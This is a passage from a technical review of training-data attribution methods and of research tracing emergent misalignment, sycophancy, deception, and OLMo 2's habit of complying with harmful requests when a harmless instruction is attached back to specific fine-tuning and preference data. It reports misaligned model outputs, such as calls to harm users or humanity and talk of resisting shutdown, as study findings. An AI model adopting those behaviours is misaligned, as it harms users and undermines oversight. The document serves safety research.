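**Approximation error.** Li and colleagues argue that in a large model, the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal is so much larger than the curvature that the score reduces to a comparison of gradients. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the curvatures are 4 and 0.5. Adding 10 to each gives 14 and 10.5, which are nearly equal. Document X then outscores document Y for flattery by 0.14 to 0.10, the same wrong order that gradients alone give. But adding only 0.1 leaves Y ahead by 1.67 to 0.49, so the argument depends on the constant being large relative to the curvature. Two of their methods, one with the Hessian and one without, did give nearly identical results.

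The derivation of influence scores assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it may not have. Throughout fine-tuning, the accuracy of the influence methods was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high.

Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data hardly changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, while the harmful data raised it by 91 points. The equal distances are limited evidence against influence scores, because a score also depends on direction. It multiplies the movement by the gradient of the behaviour, so movement in an irrelevant direction adds nothing. A stronger concern is that a gradient is a poor guide to a change as large as 91 points.

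Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, the method used in Anthropic's study, so their numbers cannot be applied directly to the lists of science fiction and AI-risk essays.

### What the formula estimates instead

Two years earlier, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that influence functions fairly accurately estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. They trained several kinds of network, deleted one random example at a time, twenty times per network, and split the mismatch between the influence estimates and the retraining results into parts.

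Influence scores differ from the results of retraining partly because influence functions describe a small change around the finished model, while retraining from scratch can end at a quite different solution. The constant added to the Hessian also contributes, because it acts as a penalty on moving the parameters. And if the original training stopped early, any further training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. Errors from linear extrapolation and from approximating the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

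Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes the result of the penalised further training that Grosse and colleagues later used to check EK-FAC. The table shows how well influence functions correlated with each version of the effect of deleting an example, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
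|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With twenty deletions per network, the low correlations are too noisy to interpret individually, but the gap between the last column and the others is clear.

Bae and colleagues say the new target is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. Its difference from retraining matters more when looking for a common origin of failures. If the same documents score high for flattery and for resistance to shutdown, the scores suggest that slightly more or less training on those documents would change both behaviours in the current model. They do not establish that a model trained from the start without those documents would show neither failure.

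### Why the scores of a group need not add up

*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) notes that attribution methods usually assume effects are additive, so they predict the effect of deleting a group by summing its members' scores. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. Retraining from scratch also led to a solution increasingly different from the one reached by continuing to train the original model.

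Even without those errors, a sum of influence scores cannot represent documents that work only in combination. Suppose a model learns to resist shutdown only if its training data includes at least one story about a thinking machine and at least one first-person account of fearing death, and the corpus has two of each. The four documents play equivalent roles, so a fair method gives them equal scores and predicts the same result whichever two the researcher keeps. But the model would still learn to resist shutdown from one story and one account, and not from two stories. If flattery depended on the accounts alone, the accounts would be a source of both failures, but no list of single-document scores could properly describe their importance.

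### Differentiating through a whole training run

Since 2025, some methods have predicted the effect of small deletions almost exactly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the weight of each training example as an input to the whole training process and calculates the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to every weight, without approximating the Hessian. The calculation works back from the last training step to the first. At each step, it finds how the weights of the examples in that batch affected everything that came later, and these contributions add up to the exact influence function.

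They also changed the question from how a new model would behave on average to how one specific model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. They fixed the starting parameters and the data order, so only the choice of training data could change the result.

MAGIC's linear datamodelling score was 0.96 when random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data were deleted, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. This is a hard test for EK-FAC, which has a different target and was not designed to predict one particular training run. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high EK-FAC influence score as a forecast of what deletion will do. MAGIC becomes less accurate as the deleted share grows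 towards 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line.

The method has two practical limits. First, training has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the data cause only small changes in the derivative, and many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred steps of ordinary training usually fixes this, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data seen in those steps. Second, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

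Comparing two failures would take only three influence calculations, one each for flattery, resistance to shutdown and a harmless control, because a query can be any single number, such as the average log-probability of a hundred flattering answers. Together they would take as much compute as 9 to 15 training runs and would score every training example for all three. The invented removal test needed twenty runs to test one list of 300 documents. Ilyas and Engstrom attributed losses on test questions, though, and nobody seems to have tried this on a pair of failures. Scoring a hundred answers separately would take far more compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces that compute by estimating many queries from a few well-chosen combinations, using a language model with 92 million parameters.

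### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Researchers have often found that deleting high-scoring training examples, or giving them extra weight, works little better in language models than doing the same to random examples. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report that filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data had very little effect on most of the behaviours they tried to remove. The scores might rank examples badly, or deletion might be a poor way to use a good ranking.

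Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 example conversations. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score every conversation for its influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then took the 1,600 highest-scoring or lowest-scoring conversations (2.5% of the data) and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced only the answers with a stock refusal or a stock agreement to help. They did the same to random sets of the same size and kept the data order fixed.

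Deleting and doubling examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and choosing 800 or 3,200 examples instead did not produce a consistent trend. Rewriting conversations to include refusals increased abstention. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 50% when refusals were written into random conversations, 60% when they were written into the highest-scoring conversations, and 63% when they were written into the lowest-scoring ones.

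They repeated the experiment on the same model, this time testing refusal of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is safer.

| Treatment of 1,600 conversations | HarmBench | WildJailbreak (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Deleted, highest-scoring for refusal | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Deleted, random | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Rewritten to comply, highest-scoring | 0.416 | 0.334 |
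| Rewritten to comply, random | 0.631 | 0.346 |

Deleting the conversations that supposedly taught refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them did great damage on HarmBench, far more than rewriting random conversations. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random conversations did almost as much damage.

Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that influence scores find examples with real leverage over a behaviour, but the behaviour need not have come from those examples. Rewriting the top examples puts 1,600 new ones into the data, and the scores indicate where new examples will have the most effect, perhaps because the questions resemble the ones in the query. Deleting the top examples changes little if the model can learn to refuse from the other 97.5% of the data. When two failures have the same top examples, a developer may therefore be able to affect both by rewriting those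 examples, even if neither failure came from them.

A side result from Luo and colleagues comes closer to comparing two failures. They chose their examples using questions that nobody can answer and questions with a false premise. Rewriting those examples improved abstention on both kinds, but it did not consistently beat random rewriting on questions that left out necessary context. So failures to abstain do not all respond to rewriting the same examples, even though they look alike.

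The study scored conversations for both abstention and refusal of harmful requests on the same model, so it could have tested how much the two sets of scores overlapped, but it reported overlap only between models. For abstention, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring conversations, where unrelated lists would share 2.5%. Oddly, between 12% and 15% of the lowest-scoring conversations for Gemma 3, which is from a different family, were among the highest-scoring ones for each of the other models. A researcher who scored flattery on one model and resistance to shutdown on another could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the failures.

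## Which bad-advice examples make a model broadly misaligned

A fine-tuning set of a few thousand conversations is small enough that researchers can score every conversation, and retraining on it takes little enough compute that they can repeat each experiment a dozen times. Research on emergent misalignment has produced many such sets. They are useful for studying whether different failures share a common origin, because each set is narrow but training on it causes several failures.

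Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity. Wang and colleagues later produced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice alone, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

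In these experiments, the failures all come from the dataset as a whole, since nothing else changed. It is harder to tell whether the same examples within it cause each failure.

### How many failures one dataset causes

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate, the share of answers that a judge model rates as misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and left out test questions on the same subjects as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment.

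Each shift is the change in a behaviour's rate as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse. A model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% has risen 40 of the remaining 80 points, so its shift is 0.5. The table gives shifts for five of the models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
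| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ministral got much worse at everything in the table. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive and hardly changed otherwise, so whether these datasets are a common source of deception and sycophancy depends on the model. The deception figures make the increases look larger than they are, because the models already deceived on 46% to 70% of test items before fine-tuning. From a base rate of 60%, a shift of 0.43 is a rise of 17 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because its unusual architecture leaves much of the model out of reach of their fine-tuning method. They trained each combination only once, so the table does not show how much results would vary between runs.

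Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions most often used to detect emergent misalignment. In the median pair, the largest difference in any one behaviour was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same model twice on different samples of questions. A study that traces one overall rate to training examples may therefore group together examples that cause different failures.

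### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI used three of OpenAI's datasets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education. They trained on 5,900 examples from each and kept the other 100 for evaluation. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with LoRA for one pass through the data.

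Each model answered 44 questions, ten times each, and a judge model rated every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned. Afterwards, over 40% were misaligned.

For their query, Paulo and colleagues used these judged answers, good and bad. For each question, they subtracted the average score from the score of each answer and used the result as a weight. With the sign set so that higher means more misaligned, the query is roughly

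f(θ) = sum over all answers of (average score for the question − score of the answer) × log-probability of the answer

If a model's four answers to a question score 0, 1, 8 and 9, the average is 4.5. Each answer's weight is the average minus its score, so the weights are 4.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −4.5. Because the weights add up to zero, a training example that makes all four answers more likely by the same amount has no influence. Features that the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, therefore cancel out. This partly replaces a harmless control behaviour, but it cannot cancel a harmless feature that only the bad answers have. If the misaligned answers were usually shorter, training examples with short answers could get high influence scores for that reason.

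They computed the scores in two ways. One used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian, and the other left out the Hessian and compared only the directions of the gradients. EK-FAC was slightly better at finding examples that mattered, but the difference was small enough that they used the faster gradient comparison for the experiments on ten other models.

### Removing and selecting examples

Paulo and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. For each condition, they used four initialisations and three data orders, for twelve runs in all. The table shows the results for the model trained on career advice when they removed a fifth of its data.

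| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The scores ranked the examples in a meaningful order, but even after the best removal, training on the remaining 4,720 examples produced eight-ninths as much misalignment as training on the full set.

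Many different small subsets of this data are enough to produce the misalignment, and no particular one is necessary. A random 5% of the examples, about 295 conversations, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole set. Paulo and colleagues got misalignment rates from about 20% to about 60%, depending on which 5% they chose. Training on only 1% had little effect, partly because it allowed so few training steps. When they repeated the data to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the effect, while the least influential 1% had almost none.

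To check whether the scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking, they divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group alone. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the top group raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom group lowered it by about 20. The rate fell from group to group, with some exceptions, so the scores also distinguished between examples in the middle of the ranking.

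Part of this gradient probably arises because some examples teach the narrow task better than others. After training on only the least influential 20%, the model gave bad advice in the field it was trained on slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. An example can therefore score high for broad misalignment because it teaches bad career advice well. If the same examples ranked highest for two failures, a researcher would need to rule out this explanation, for instance by comparing models that give bad advice in the trained field equally often.

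The classifier in the table is WildGuard, which rates requests and answers for harm. It labelled all the wrong advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. Removing the top-ranked examples did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In another test, they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so about 92% of the time. Removing WildGuard's top 20% eliminated more bad advice, but removing EK-FAC's top 20% reduced misalignment slightly more, so the examples that looked most harmful were not always the ones that did the most to misalign the model.

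Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential, and that their scores don't capture how examples interact. The career examples ranked highest for influence contain absurd instructions. One tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting, and another tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been an undercover agent. The lowest-ranked examples are mostly unhelpful, such as recommending an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Training loss and length predicted almost nothing.

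### Queries from one kind of question work for another

The most relevant result for a common origin is in the appendix, where Paulo and colleagues sorted the 44 questions into three groups. "Persona and worldview" covers what the model would do as ruler of the world and whether humans should always control AI. "Everyday interpersonal advice" includes a user who is fed up with her husband, and "Safety and harm" covers emergencies such as a child who may have swallowed a battery. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often to the safety and harm questions. These are closest to the training data because most of them are requests for advice, while the persona and worldview questions are furthest from it.

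For each group, they built a query from its questions alone, ranked the training examples, retrained on selections from that ranking, and measured misalignment on every group. Rankings built from one group also predicted misalignment on the others, and using the matching group gave a slight advantage at most. Queries built from 22 or 36 of the questions gave very similar results to queries built from all 44.

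The researchers used one kind of failure to find examples, changed the data accordingly, and saw another kind of failure change too. This is much closer to a test of common origin than comparing two lists is. The examples that push a model towards dangerous advice about overdoses seem to be largely the same ones that push it towards hostile views about humanity, at least among wrong answers to questions about cars, careers and education.

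The result would be stronger with three additions:

- The appendix does not give the share of top examples that the three rankings have in common. The rankings could transfer because the same examples top every list, or because different examples on each list do the same job.
- There was no unrelated control behaviour. If the most influential examples also changed how the model writes recipes, the transfer would say less about misalignment in particular.
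- All three groups used the same judge and the same scale. "Misaligned" covers a careless answer about a head for heights and a wish to rule the world, so the query for each group may contain a component that the judge punishes everywhere.

The groups also sort the questions by type rather than by the failure they test for. Dangerous advice and contempt for humans are distinct failures, but a malicious character would say both kinds of thing. Sycophancy fits such a character less obviously, and no group in this study isolates it. Domingues and colleagues found that sycophancy often hardly changed when deception did.

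### Models disagree about which examples matter

Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, but the examples in each fifth differed from model to model.

For car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two runs with a correlation of 0.8 share about two-thirds of their top fifth, and two models with a correlation of 0.45 share about 40%, compared with 20% for unrelated rankings.

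Tracing the same failure in the same model twice does not give exactly the same list of training examples, so the lists for two failures cannot be expected to match completely. If the lists for flattery and resistance to shutdown overlapped by two-thirds when measured on two separately trained copies of a model, that would be as much overlap as the method could reasonably show.

The correlations are between estimates, so Paulo and colleagues also tested them by retraining. They ranked the examples using Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and used each ranking to filter the data for Olmo. These rankings worked, but mostly less well than Olmo's own. Models from the same family did not reliably agree more than models from different families, and rankings that transferred well from one model to another did not necessarily transfer well in the other direction.

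### Scoring examples against a trait

Using judged answers makes the query less sensitive to wording, but it still defines the failure by particular outputs. Kowal and colleagues, including Paulo and his co-author Louis Jaburi, replaced the output with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, a method they call Concept Influence.

Let a(x, θ) be the list of activations at one layer when the model reads text x, and let v be the direction for sycophancy. Researchers can get v by comparing the model's activations under a system prompt that asks for the trait with its activations under one that asks for the opposite. The quantity to trace is how strongly the activations point along v:

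f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

influence of z on the trait = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the ordinary influence function with a new f. The text x still matters because the activations are computed on it. For x, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that scored highest for the trait, usually the top five.

The formula takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues show that dropping parts of it leads to two much faster methods that others already used:

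1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring the curvature. The score becomes −∇f(θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ), a comparison of two gradients.
2. Split each gradient at the chosen layer. By the chain rule, the score equals −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on z, and M describes how a parameter change learned from z carries over to the activations on x.
3. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · g. This no longer depends on x. It measures whether training on z pushes the activations towards the trait.
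4. Approximate that push by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the answer the model would have given anyway. The score is now v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)], known as projection difference.
5. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(training answer), the vector filter.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function for an output | 1,161 seconds |
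| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two exclude approximating and inverting the Hessian. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt.

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer can change the ranking. In an invented example, one training answer scores 0.8 along the sycophancy direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 0.7. Another training answer scores 0.6, and the model's own answer scores 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. Projection difference ranks the second higher, by 0.5 to 0.1. The second would probably change the model more, because the first adds little to what the model already does.

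Steps 1 and 3 are drastic simplifications, and a real H or M may be far from the identity matrix. The case for the fast methods depends on how well they work when someone retrains on the data they select.

### "Evil" and sycophancy on the same four datasets

The bad halves of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. They ran the filtering experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top examples for a trait made the model show the trait less, and training on only those examples made it show the trait more. On insecure code, Qwen's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the best selections.

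The best method differed between the traits. The table summarises the results for Qwen.

| Dataset | Filtering for "evil" | Filtering for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme opinions | Concept Influence best; both fast methods beat ordinary influence functions | Projection difference best |
| Bad medical advice | Concept Influence best; both fast methods beat ordinary influence functions | Projection difference best |
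| Insecure code | Concept Influence best | Concept Influence and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions |
| Mathematical mistakes | Concept Influence best; the vector filter sometimes failed completely | Concept Influence and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions |

Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference succeeded on sycophancy because the original Qwen model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5. Subtracting its own answers would then help to find the examples that make the model more sycophantic. On Llama, all the direction-based methods beat ordinary influence functions for both traits, and the vector filter did especially well at tracing sycophancy to the opinions and medical sets. Insecure code did not misalign Llama.

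One dataset therefore raised both traits, and filtering by influence lowered both. Kowal and colleagues do not report whether the same examples raised both traits. They also do not report how filtering for "evil" affected sycophancy, which would be equivalent to Paulo's test of transfer between question groups. Either comparison would have required little extra work, since they had already computed both sets of scores and retrained the models.

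The overlap would need careful interpretation because half of every dataset is harmless. If the top 20% of examples for "evil" and the top 20% for sycophancy both came entirely from the bad half, each list would contain 40% of the bad examples, and two otherwise unrelated lists would share about 40% of their entries. Lists drawn at random from the whole dataset would share about 20%, so comparing the result with that figure would make a common origin look likely even if the scores had only separated good advice from bad.

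With the fast methods, the two lists can also overlap regardless of what the examples would do in training. The vector filter scores an example by how far it points along v, so the lists will overlap if the directions for "evil" and sycophancy are similar inside the model. Such an overlap is evidence about how the model represents the traits.

Kowal and colleagues note that the fast methods also work less well when the fine-tuning data differs greatly from the situations in which the failure appears. For example, a worked mathematics problem with a wrong answer does not look evil, so a filter for evil text cannot find it, even if training on it makes the model worse. They recommend the fast methods when the data and the failure are closely related, and the gradient-based methods when they differ greatly. The data and the failure will often differ greatly when one source causes two unlike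 failures.

Concept Influence also lets researchers compare failures by theme. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable topics. For an answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly, because the answer also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence also lowered the "evil" score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Running the same analysis for "evil" and sycophancy would show whether the two traits draw on the same themes even when they share few individual examples.

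### Does the effect depend on a shared trait or on nearby data?

Concept Influence assumes that one direction can represent a trait regardless of which data produced it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give reasons to doubt that such a direction exists for misalignment in general. They fine-tuned models on different datasets and, from each model, extracted the direction that separated misaligned from aligned behaviour. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

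They also removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different narrow datasets, but those datasets all had the same format, with a user asking for advice.

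The format of the training examples affects how misaligned a model becomes. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Moving data from an advice or chat format to code reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, while rewriting insecure code as advice increased it. Two failures may therefore share a source because both appear in response to the same format of question, whatever the content of the training examples.

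They propose a simpler account of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning does the most damage on prompts that resemble the training data. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more "evil" answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, but the pattern also held across many other layers.

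This fits the results of Paulo and colleagues, whose safety questions resembled the training data most and drew the most misaligned answers. It also complicates the removal test. If flattery appears mainly on prompts similar to the bad advice and resistance to shutdown mainly on dissimilar ones, deleting the advice would greatly reduce flattery but barely reduce resistance to shutdown, even though the advice caused both. Comparing the two failures on prompts that are about equally similar to the advice would help.

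Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that the models have not acquired a general evil persona, because the original models, when instructed to be evil, gave answers with no consistent relation to distance. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their evidence. The correlation for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models tested, so the average of about −0.08 describes none of them well. And a model could adopt a persona more readily in contexts that resemble the ones where it learned to, which would also produce a relation to distance.

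Other results suggest the effect is easy to disturb. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. An ablation that deletes the shared examples behind two failures should therefore change as little else as possible. Correcting the answers in those examples, while keeping their length and format, would be a cleaner test than removing them.

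## Removing the blamed examples from OLMo's post-training

Researchers built the bad-advice datasets to make models fail, and each contained little besides bad advice. A developer's own post-training data mixes many sources and isn't meant to cause failures. In 2026, two groups tried to trace behaviours to post-training data in the OLMo family, whose training data is public. One group deleted the examples it blamed for a harmful behaviour and reduced that behaviour by 63%. The other tried to remove seven behaviours and clearly succeeded with only one. The reason for this difference matters because a removal test on two failures can only work if deleting data weakens at least one of them.

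### A harmful habit that nobody planted

The Allen Institute automatically assembled 378,341 pairs of answers for OLMo 2's preference training. It collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that this training had a side effect. Before it, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests almost every time. Afterwards it still refused plain harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user attached a harmless extra instruction. On 120 prompts of this kind from real chatbot users, with 100 answers to each, 7.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with about 25% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A judge model labelled the answers as harmful or not, and its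 labels matched a human's on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

Safety tests usually pose a harmful request on its own, so they would miss this behaviour.

### Scoring a pair by the difference between its answers

Preference training pushes a model towards the preferred answer in each pair and away from the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri represented that push as a direction in the model's activations. Let a(r) be the activations of the model before preference training, averaged over the words of answer r. Then

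pair vector = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

behaviour vector = a(harmful answer given after preference training) − a(refusal given before it)

score of the pair = cosine similarity between the two vectors

This is close to the projection difference method from the previous section, except that the second answer comes from the training data instead of the model.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers and the behaviour vector was (3, 4). A pair with the vector (4, 3) scores 0.96, so training on it should push the model towards the behaviour. A pair with the vector (−3, −4) scores −1 and should push the model away from it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a pair with the vector (0.4, 0.3) also scores 0.96, although its two answers hardly differ.

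The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that got a harmful answer only from the model after preference training, and only with the extra instruction attached. They averaged the 150 activation differences at one middle layer to get the behaviour vector. As a check, they added the vector to the activations of the model before preference training. Its harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% with the extra instruction and barely changed without it, so the vector represents this particular habit rather than harmfulness in general.

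Ranking all 378,341 pairs this way took 12 hours on one H100 chip and cost about $30. A gradient-based method called LESS took 128 hours ($320), and asking a judge model to rate the toxicity of every answer cost $500. The $30 doesn't include building the behaviour vector.

### Deleting pairs and switching their labels

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the preference training after either deleting the highest-ranked pairs or switching their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.6% with the data unchanged.

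| Change to the data | Random pairs | LESS | Judge model | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted 3,000 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Deleted 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Deleted 30,000 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Switched 3,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Switched 12,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Switched 30,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%. Switching the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%. The three random deletions gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, which is a rough measure of how much results vary between training runs. The published error bars don't include this variation, because they only cover the choice of test prompts. Most of the targeted deletions still gave rates far outside that range.

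The 78% reduction overstates the effect of choosing the top-ranked pairs, because switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by 35%. Switching random labels lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.5%, about as much as switching the top-ranked ones did. Wrong labels probably weaken preference training as a whole and leave the model closer to its earlier state, in which it refused more. Deleting the top-ranked pairs instead left mathematics and instruction following unchanged. The model refused slightly more harmless requests, but it also did so after random deletion.

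The activation method is not clearly the best way to rank examples. It did worst of the three methods with 3,000 deletions and did best only with 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that LESS got worse at 30,000 because gradients become noisy for examples that resemble the behaviour less.

Deletion worked because the model had learned the behaviour directly from pairs with the wrong label. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the user made a harmful or crude request, often with detailed instructions, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had presumably given the higher grade to the answer that did what the user asked.

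Four of the 20 models in the pool wrote 26% of all preferred answers but 46% of those in the top 3,000 pairs. Deleting every pair that involved those four cut the rate of harmful answers to 2.3%. A variant of the ranking picked a slightly different four, and deleting their pairs cut the rate to 1.2%, about 85% below the original rate. LESS and the judge model each picked yet another four, and deleting those also cut the rate by more than half. But the first two deletions each removed roughly a quarter of the data or more, and the researchers give no random-removal baseline for any of the deletions, so some of the effect may come from the amount deleted.

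### Grouping behaviours without naming them first

Everything so far requires knowing which behaviour to trace, but the same vectors can also be used to look for behaviours that nobody has named. Xiao and Aranguri took a random sample of real user prompts and computed how the model's answer to each one changed during preference training. They also took a random sample of training pairs and put the similarity between every prompt and every pair in a grid, with one row per prompt and one column per pair. They then used a standard clustering method to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other.

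Several blocks appeared in the grid. One linked prompts that now drew answers full of bold headings to pairs whose preferred answers used bold headings. In another, the model had learned to give longer replies to short greetings. A third linked the mislabelled pairs to harmful requests that the model now obeyed. The same requests scored strongly negative against a fourth group of pairs, whose preferred answers were refusals, so the dataset was training the model both to obey and to refuse such requests. The blocks reappeared in other random samples. Direct measurement also confirmed the formatting and greeting changes. For instance, the number of bold markers per answer had risen from about 1.1 to about 6.1.

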